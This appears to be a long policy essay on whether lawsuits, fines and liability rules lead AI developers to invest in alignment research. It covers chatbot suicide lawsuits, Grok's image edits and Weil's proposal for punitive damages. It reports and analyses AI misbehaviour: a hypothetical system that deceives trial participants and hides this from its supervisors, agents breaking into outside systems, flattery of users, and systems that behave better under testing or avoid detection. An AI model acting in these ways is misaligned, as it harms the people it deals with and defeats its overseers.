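OpenAI made a wider range of changes after Adam Raine's parents sued it on 26 August 2025. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In a blog post that day about helping people in crisis, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on.

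OpenAI added parental controls on 29 September. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began to use age prediction, which estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. Minors identified this way get a more restricted version, as does anyone whose age is uncertain, so some adults have to prove their age to get the ordinary version back.

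Between these two measures, OpenAI retrained the model. It reported in October 2025 that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped define good responses and judge the results. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version, so the failure rate fell by about three-fifths. OpenAI had chosen hard cases for the test, so failures in ordinary use should be rarer.

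But ordinary use is so widespread that even a small failure rate would affect many people at risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users.

OpenAI's retraining of the model's behaviour went beyond the events in the lawsuit, and beyond what it needed to do to avoid a second Raine case. It trained the model to respond better to people with delusions or mania and to people who had become emotionally dependent on it. It also added emotional dependence to its standard tests for future models. The share of acceptable answers on that measure rose from 50% to 97%.

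Publishing the figures also carried a legal risk. OpenAI reported that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm than GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. A plaintiff could cite that as evidence that GPT-4o could have been safer. Companies that suffered data breaches often had their lawyers suppress such findings. OpenAI may have judged that the good publicity was worth the risk, since the figures also showed its current product improving.

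According to Bloomberg Government, the Raine family also alleges that OpenAI already had technology to detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI blocked the kind of request it expected to be sued over. Copyright owners had been suing AI developers since 2023, well before the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI.

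### Grok's edited photographs

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of large numbers of women and some children. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, it announced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothing.

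The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one two days later and then ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission began a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. xAI introduced all its main restrictions before any of these authorities had imposed a fine over Grok. None of the three fines the Commission had imposed under that Act by July 2026 was for Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 12 January, which may have been a more immediate worry for the company than a fine in a year or two.

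The first restriction put the harmful feature behind a paywall but did not remove it. The second was apparently a filter, and it often failed. Later in January, Reuters journalists tested Grok by asking it to alter photographs of themselves, telling it that the people shown did not consent. In the first round, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. Users caused the incidents by requesting the images, but a model disposed to respect the people in a photograph would have refused even without a filter.

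The table sorts these changes by the closest of the five responses.

| Company | Legal or political threat | Change | Date | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mayor considered suing in 2023 | ChatGPT stopped at certain names | By November 2024 | Output filtering |
| Character.AI | Lawsuits by three families | Separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Behavioural retraining and filtering |
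| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit | Parental controls | September 2025 | Access restriction |
| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit | Retraining with clinicians | October 2025 | Behavioural retraining |
| Google | Senator's complaint | Gemma withdrawn from AI Studio | October–November 2025 | Access restriction |
| Character.AI | More lawsuits, proposed laws | Open-ended chat closed to minors | November 2025 | Access restriction |
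| OpenAI | Raine and later lawsuits | Age prediction | January 2026 | Access restriction |
| xAI | Investigations in several countries | Image editing limited, then filtered | January 2026 | Access restriction, then filtering |
| Google | Publishers' complaint | False summary replaced | By May 2026 | Unclear |

The table lists product changes, which is partly why no row mentions alignment research. It also leaves out legal defence, which would otherwise appear in nearly every row.

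### Where the lawsuits stand

The oldest large group of cases is in San Francisco. In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). They are now Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in which one judge handles the shared questions. Tech Justice Law Project says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o and came from several counties. The Raine family opposed coordination, according to the court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which also paused the cases until a judge was assigned.

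Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side until August, a year after the Raines sued, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs continue to file new cases, including one about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father blames conversations with ChatGPT for the boy's death, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports.

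Some related cases are outside the group. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in two deaths, because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

State governments joined in during 2026.

| Plaintiff | Filed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
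| Florida | June 2026 | The first of the state suits listed here |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | Separate but coordinated suits with long identical passages |
| Oregon | 17 November 2026 | A demand for $2.035 billion |

Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harmful advice and features that the state calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

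Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. The states say OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The harms they list are violence, suicide, delusions, bad medical and tax advice, and the collection of children's data. They also describe the flattery of some OpenAI models as a deliberate way to keep people using the product. Because flattery is a tendency across many conversations, this allegation concerns the model's disposition more directly than a claim about one death does.

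Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, has sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowing that ChatGPT harms children and failing to "meaningfully fix" it (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Oregon brought its case more than a year after OpenAI introduced parental controls, so shallow measures have not ended the company's legal exposure. The state wants stronger safeguards as well as money (OPB, 2026, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*). If a court orders safeguards, their wording will matter a great deal, because building a working age check would require very different work from building a model that doesn't encourage dependence.

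OpenAI answered the October suits by pointing to its existing protections for teenagers. It also said it wanted industry-wide policies, Levy reports. Meta had likewise urged its competitors to adopt the safety measures it accepted in its August settlement. A company that has to pay for a safeguard has an interest in making its rivals pay for it too. Such lobbying can spread a good measure faster than lawsuits would, but a company would be more likely to lobby for measures it already has than for research it hasn't done.

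Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November over AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Platkin LLP, they ask for a court order rather than money.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability may apply to a chatbot's defects if the law treats the chatbot as a product. If the law treats it as a service, an injured person will usually have to prove negligence, which is harder to prove when the developer uses standard filters.

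Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that software isn't a tangible good and so falls outside strict product liability. A federal judge in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss in May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes. The judge held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions in it, according to Humanoid Liability's *The Ruling That Changed Everything*.

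That distinction could affect what developers fix. Courts can easily treat the lack of an age check or a way to report a conversation as a defect in an app, but a model's tendency to encourage a lonely child is harder to separate from the words it writes. If other courts make the same distinction, strict liability will give developers a strong reason to improve the features around a model and a weaker one to change the model itself.

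The judge also refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

OpenAI is contesting the same point in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. Far more could be at stake there, because a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could apply to every case in the group.

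Until courts decide whether strict liability or negligence applies, a developer has to guess its expected penalty. Suppose it faces 50 claims of $10 million each and thinks it would lose 60% of them under strict liability but 20% under negligence. It would then expect to pay $300 million under strict liability and $100 million under negligence. If it considers the two standards equally likely, it will plan for $200 million, and a ruling that settles the standard could raise or lower that by half.

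### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

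According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states now cite this unfulfilled pledge as part of what they call a façade of safety. This is the clearest link so far between a monetary penalty and alignment research. Breaking the voluntary pledge carried no financial penalty in 2024 but may lead to a large one in 2027.

Penalties for broken safety promises could lead developers to keep their promises or to stop making them. A developer that expects to pay for breaking a promise has more reason to keep it, but even more reason not to make one, or to make it too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Consumer protection law punishes companies for misleading people about their safety work, which a company doesn't do if it promises nothing and spends nothing on that work.

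The pledge was also smaller than it sounds. OpenAI has reported that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Twenty per cent of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what the company had two years later. (This treats the power it had "secured" in July 2023 as the capacity it ran that year. Contracts for future computers would make the figure larger.)

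### Did spending on alignment change?

A test of whether penalties increase alignment research would compare how much money, staff and computing power each developer gave it before and after the lawsuits. Companies and former employees have made only some of these figures public, and those are hard to combine.

Companies risk penalties for misleading investors in securities filings, but the research and development totals they report there are too broad to show whether alignment spending has changed. For 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion and Meta reported $43.9 billion, covering everything from data centre design to virtual reality headsets. If Alphabet spent $200 million a year on alignment research (an invented figure) and then doubled it, its total would rise by only 0.4%.

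Staff numbers are more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. The same month, Google DeepMind's alignment researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Neither company had been sued over a death by then, so their legal exposure was fairly similar. Something other than penalties must explain why one team shrank while the other grew, most likely the views of managers and researchers.

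OpenAI's actions since the Raine lawsuit are mixed evidence. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health, a subject closely related to the lawsuits. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. It is mildly encouraging that the larger grant was for work less tied to specific incidents, but both amounts are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. That month OpenAI also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which had mostly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so the closure probably had little effect on technical research.

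In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Somebody could use this as a baseline and repeat the count for the period since the lawsuits began. OpenAI has continued to publish in this area. In July 2026, when it was probably the most heavily sued chatbot developer, it published work with Apollo Research on models that try to please their graders. But that research doesn't concern a harm in any of the suits described here, and OpenAI was already publishing on similar problems before those suits.

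Counting papers can also mislead. A company whose lawyers worry that its research could be used as evidence may do the same research but publish less of it, as happened with investigations of data breaches. A company may also call ordinary safety training "alignment" because judges, investors and job applicants like the word.

Consistent data over time are missing for each developer. The data would need to start well before August 2025 and show how many people and how much computing power went into work on the causes of bad behaviour, separately from filters and retraining against known failures. Without such data, nobody can say whether alignment's share of safety spending rose or fell after the lawsuits, even if total spending clearly increased.

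### Other reasons to change a product

Even the visible product changes may owe less to penalties than their timing suggests. The best example involved no lawsuit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that many complained, and the company withdrew it within days. It then investigated and publicly explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

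OpenAI had found a cause of the flattery in its training process, a deeper response than most in the table. It investigated because customers and commentators noticed the flattery, and perhaps because its researchers wanted to know. The finding supports the explanation suggested earlier for the Raine case, that training rewarded answers users liked. But customers won't always complain, because many people want a flattering chatbot. The states now allege that OpenAI profited from the flattery.

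Publicity can change a developer's behavior as quickly as pressure from customers can. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. No court was involved, though Meta's lawyers must have known that a jury would react badly to the document.

Concern for its image may also make a company less careful. Before killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, an 18-year-old had violent conversations with ChatGPT. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's safety team wanted to report the account to the authorities but was overridden by public relations officials, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the allegation is true, the company risked much more embarrassment than it avoided. OpenAI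 disputes the lawsuits' account of its decisions.

The lawsuits coincided almost completely with pressure from lawmakers and regulators. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors two weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots and one day after US senators proposed a national ban for minors. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on the day Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate, five days after the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it and six other companies. Any of these events could have been enough to prompt the companies' announcements.

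OpenAI had also started some of the work before the Raines sued. Three weeks earlier, it had announced break reminders and its work with doctors on mental health. The lawsuit probably sped up the parental controls, which OpenAI introduced about a month later. It is much harder to say whether the October retraining would have happened without the lawsuit.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect

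Comparing developers before and after they were sued would mostly measure the effect of the incident, because a child's death also brings publicity, regulators and grief among the staff. It would be better to start with an event that changes the expected penalty without any new harm, such as a ruling in the San Francisco cases on whether ChatGPT is a product. The timing of that ruling depends on the court, and it would raise or lower the cost of every incident at once.

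Such a ruling would affect some developers more than others. A company that mostly serves the public would have a lot at stake, while one that mostly sells coding tools to businesses would have less, since contracts can decide who pays. The researcher could then use the difference-in-differences method, as economists did for NetzDG, and calculate

effect = (change in alignment share among exposed developers) − (change in alignment share among the others)

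where alignment share is the percentage of technical staff, or of computing power, that works on alignment. Suppose the share rises from 4% to 5% at the exposed developers and from 6% to 6.5% at the others. The estimated effect is then half a percentage point.

Having so few large developers makes it very hard to tell whether exposure to fines and damages leads them to invest more in alignment. With six developers, two of them heavily exposed, there are 15 possible pairs. Even if exposure had no effect, there would be a one in 15 chance that the two exposed developers increased the share of their resources spent on alignment more than all the others did. With only one exposed developer, the chance would be one in six.

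Galasso and Luo had more evidence because they could compare different devices made by the same company. An AI researcher could similarly compare a company's work on a harm that led to lawsuits, such as encouraging suicide, with its work on one that didn't, such as encouraging reckless investments. This comparison would detect new filters and narrow retraining, but it would miss the best possible result, which is research that reduces both harms. If a company responded to lawsuits by studying why its model agrees with people, the difference between the two harms would be close to zero, and the lawsuits would seem to have had no effect.

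Penalties on one developer may also influence others, as fines on some American paper mills influenced other mills. If Anthropic and Google respond to lawsuits against OpenAI by doing more alignment research, comparing OpenAI with them will underestimate the lawsuits' effect on OpenAI.

The data would have to be better than what companies now volunteer. A regulator or auditor could collect staff and computing figures in confidence, and people who didn't know which companies had been sued could decide which projects counted as alignment research. The state lawsuits might produce some of this data sooner. The eight attorneys general have a reason to demand OpenAI's records of how much computing power its safety researchers requested and how much they received, because their case relies on the broken computing pledge.

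## Do penalties for small incidents reduce the risk of very large ones?

Large developers can afford the penalties described so far. But an AI system might do more harm than any company could pay for, such as by helping terrorists build a biological weapon. A court could collect only a fraction of the damages, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no working courts. Penalties can probably make such disasters less likely only if they are imposed for the smaller incidents that come first.

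### Harms too large to pay for

A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be careful. In the same way, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

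Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause minimises x + p(x)·y, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and y is its assets. The formula uses the company's assets instead of the full loss because the company can't pay more than it has.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer that has $5 billion and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns show each programme's cost plus the expected loss.

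| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer buys the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone else.

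Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing. If courts required the advanced programme, this developer would buy it for $50 million rather than face a total of $60 million with the basic one. If they required the comprehensive programme, it would stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. It would need about $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive programme became its cheapest choice, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

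Some developers are rich enough to pay for large harms, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. US regulators value a life at $10 million, which would put the loss at $10 trillion.

Governments could require developers to buy insurance, which would put more money at stake. Shavell (2005) writes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. Weil told Filan in a podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that existing policies also tend to cap coverage at around $10 billion. That amount would cover about 1,000 deaths.

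The prospect of bankruptcy can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused harm it can't pay for and is waiting for the court's judgment. Only a huge profit could save it, and it has little left to lose, so it may rush out an even riskier system.

### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes that a developer should pay for the risk of a catastrophe when its system causes a smaller harm that points to that risk. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The developer was lucky that the system's goal was only to complete a trial, because a system willing to deceive people for a more ambitious goal could have done much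 more harm.

The court would then work out the damages in four steps.

1. It awards ordinary compensation. If 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, this comes to $10 million.
2. The jury estimates the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that the developer took by deploying the system. Suppose it finds a 0.2% chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm on average.
3. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of $2 billion.
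4. The court adds that $2 billion as punitive damages and divides it among the 100 participants, who receive $20 million each on top of their compensation.

The 1/p multiplier discussed earlier makes up for victims who never sue. Weil's punitive damages make up for victims who never could.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

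S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction compares elasticities, which measure how much preventing one harm also prevents another. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's risk of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

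Suppose the same system also miscalculated some doses, injuring another 100 people just as badly. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 1 and checks on the arithmetic have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Punitive damages would still total $2 billion, with about $16.7 million going to each deceived participant and about $3.3 million to each victim of a wrong dose.

### Preventing the small incident but not the large one

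A developer could respond by preventing the small incidents without changing the risk of a catastrophe. In the clinical trial, a filter might block deceptive messages to patients, but the system would be just as likely to deceive people where the filter didn't apply. Weil told Filan that this was a real worry.

Weil proposes the heaviest punitive damages for injuries that developers would tend to prevent in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely. A developer would pay more if its system deceived a patient than if it miscalculated a dose, because a system that has learned not to deceive people is probably safer in general.

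But elasticity depends on the precaution as well as the injury. The risk of catastrophe may fall by just as much if the developer ends the deception through alignment research, but it may not fall at all if the developer uses a filter. A jury would have to decide which method to assume, and the filter will often be cheaper. The elasticities in Weil's formula also affect only how the money is divided among plaintiffs, not the total, so they do little to stop a developer from choosing the filter.

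The fraction CP/CT gives better protection. If a filter reliably prevents 99 of the 100 injuries, the one patient still injured accounts for all the compensable harm and receives the whole $2 billion. The filter reduces the compensation the developer pays, but it doesn't reduce the punitive damages unless it prevents every injury.

That exception could be important. Suppose the trial would certainly injure all 100 participants without a filter, and a filter reduces the chance of this to 10%. The effect depends on how the court measures CT. Weil defines it as the harm the developer could have expected, but later suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually caused.

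| | CT is the expected harm | CT is the actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $1m | $10m |
| Punitive damages if the injuries happen | $20bn | $2bn |
| Expected punitive damages with the filter | $2bn | $200m |

If the court uses the actual harm, the filter saves the developer $1.8 billion in expected punitive damages without making a catastrophe any less likely. If the court uses the expected harm, the filter saves nothing for a developer that can pay $20 billion. But a developer with only $5 billion has a 10% chance of losing all of it, an expected loss of $500 million, so the filter still saves it $1.5 billion. This is the judgment-proof problem that the proposal was meant to solve.

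Companies in other industries have reduced small accidents without noticing a much larger danger. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. An independent panel later concluded that relying on those rates had obscured the risk of a major accident.

### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil suggests that expert evaluators estimate N by listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that the system would do it if capable. For example, a system might have a 10% chance of being able to design a deadly virus and a 1% chance of doing so if it can. It might also have a 2% chance of being able to shut down a power grid and a 5% chance of doing so if it can. Each danger then has a probability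 of 0.1%, and the two add up to the 0.2% in the clinical trial example. The evaluators won't think of everything, so Weil treats the sum as a lower bound. They may also underestimate the second probability if the system behaves better in tests than in real use.

The jury would also have to ignore what the incident revealed about the risk, because it is supposed to decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated before deployment. The incident makes it more likely that the system was misaligned, but less likely that the system will cause a catastrophe, since the developer will probably withdraw it.

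Weil doesn't think juries need to be accurate, as long as they aren't biased in one direction. A developer decides how careful to be before it knows the award, so only the average award should affect its decision. This argument is weaker when a developer can't pay the largest awards. If juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $20 billion, the average award is $10.1 billion, but a developer with $5 billion would pay only $2.6 billion on average.

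The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with how many items an incident meets on a checklist of warning signs. That would leave juries less discretion, but Weil told Filan that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary and that many of the items wouldn't have a yes-or-no answer. Weil also notes that any policy on AI risk needs some estimate of how large the risk is. A jury at least knows how one system failed, which a regulator writing rules in advance does not.

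American law would have to change before a court could use either formula. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the punitive award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make such a large change, so legislatures would probably have to.

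### If dangerous systems give no warning

The proposal depends on small incidents coming first. If a developer is confident that its system will either work well or cause a catastrophe, it has no reason to expect punitive damages.

Filan worried that the most capable systems might do serious harm without anyone catching them beforehand. Weil answered that some dangerous systems would be short-sighted enough to reveal themselves, and that others would attempt something ambitious and fail. Penalties can work even if these small incidents never happen, because developers will be careful if they think such incidents are likely. But Weil accepted that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses, and that preventing those would need other policies.

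Events in 2026 are mild evidence that near misses will be common. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). But these warnings don't always arrive in time. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. If incidents become rarer with future systems, it may be hard to tell whether the systems have become safer or better at avoiding detection.

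### Should liability or regulation come first?

Because damages have these limits, van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should fill gaps and support regulation. Regulators can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, even if the developer has little money.

They also worry about overconfidence. The threat of damages only deters a company that recognises the danger, and the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that underestimate the risk most. A safety rule applies to them whatever they believe about the risk. It is also hard for a particular person to claim damages for some harms, such as election interference.

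Lawsuits may still be worth keeping once regulation is in place. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A developer that breaks a safety rule is also more likely to lose a negligence case, which gives it another reason to follow the rule.

Weil would instead rely mainly on liability, because nobody yet knows which rules would make very capable AI safe. A regulator can require known precautions, but it can't easily order a company to discover new ones. Liability leaves that search to the companies, which have most of the expertise. Legislators could address developers' overconfidence by requiring more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince a more cautious insurer to cover the system before deploying it.

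The two sides also disagree about nuclear power as a model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators can owe after an accident and requires them to have insurance up to that limit. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the act as an example of how legislators can reshape liability. Weil objects that such a limit makes sense only when regulators know how to make the technology safe, as they do with nuclear plants.

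In practice the two positions are fairly close. Weil admits that compulsory insurance is partly regulation. If a system could cause $1 trillion of harm and insurers will cover only $10 billion, the government still has to decide whether to allow the system. For catastrophes without near misses, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case, because a rule that applies before deployment doesn't need an earlier incident to trigger it.

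Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has moved further towards regulation. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law was the best way to govern it, but by 2026 considered regulation urgent because highly dangerous capabilities were starting to emerge.

### Will penalties silence incident reports?

A small incident can't lead to a penalty if nobody outside the company knows about it. Developers have recently published a good deal about their own failures. Forlini reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

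In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). About two weeks later, OpenAI described six more incidents in its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The Reuters report may have encouraged OpenAI to publish more, but OpenAI is unlikely to have designed the whole framework in two weeks.

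State lawyers quickly used OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, citing them in the eight lawsuits of October 2026. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. This gives OpenAI's lawyers a good reason to recommend saying less, as lawyers often do after a data breach.

However, hiding an incident can cost a developer more if it is exposed. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in claims if it publishes an incident, and $100 million if it hides it and a journalist finds out. Publishing is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The chance may well be that high when an agent breaks into another organisation's system, because the victim can notice. This is less likely when an agent misbehaves inside the developer's own network and harms nobody. Penalties are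 therefore most likely to discourage developers from reporting near misses, even though other developers could learn from them before anyone is hurt.

Weil's proposal would give developers more reason to hide incidents. If the developer in the clinical trial admitted what had happened, it would owe $2.01 billion. A court could punish concealment much more heavily, but a developer with $5 billion can't lose more than that. It would therefore lose less on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure was above about 40%.

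Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by protecting people who report mistakes. American pilots can report an unintentional violation to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, though not after a crime or an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration chose NASA to collect the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them.

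Denmark went further in 2001. It protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Controllers must have left most incidents unreported before the change, since flying had not become 60 times more dangerous.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that openness need not increase legal costs. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors to patients and offer compensation. Relative to the number of patients, new claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the policy may explain only part of the change.

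An AI developer that reports an incident may risk billions of dollars, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence, and the developer has lawyers to help it decide what to say. Protection for developers that report incidents would have to cover lawsuits as well as fines, for example by preventing plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence while leaving them free to prove their injuries in other ways. That would be hard to combine with Weil's punitive damages, because a jury would need the developer's account of what went wrong to estimate how much worse the harm could have been.

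## Which kinds of penalty would reward deeper work?

A penalty will lead a developer to invest in alignment research only if the research costs less than the penalty and nothing cheaper, such as a filter, an age limit or a document, would also avoid it. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses are one attempt to meet these conditions. Lawmakers and courts can also order a company to change its product, follow safety procedures, buy insurance or stop selling altogether.

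### Compulsory changes to a product

Meta's settlement with American states in August 2026 combined a very large payment with binding changes to Facebook and Instagram. The states had accused Meta of designing the apps to hook children, misleading the public about the dangers and collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied the accusations and settled less than ten days into a federal trial.

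Meta's settlement over teen social media use guarantees $12 billion in payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta owes about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and pay comparable sums, for a total of $17.1 billion. Other reports put the total at $18 billion because Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*). Meta's announcement (2026) gives the larger total, with about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, spread over ten years.

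Most of the product changes also last ten years, but the two strictest initially last only five. They become stricter and last longer if Meta's rivals join.

| Term for users under 18 | Now | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, which only a parent can lift | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |

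The tighter daily limit is less strict than it looks, because a teenager who uses both apps equally would still get two hours.

Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, argues that the settlement's design terms matter more than the money, which is about 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the decade. At its 2025 rate of profit, Meta earns the average yearly payment of $1.7 billion in about ten days. A new default also protects teenagers whose parents would never have found the setting.

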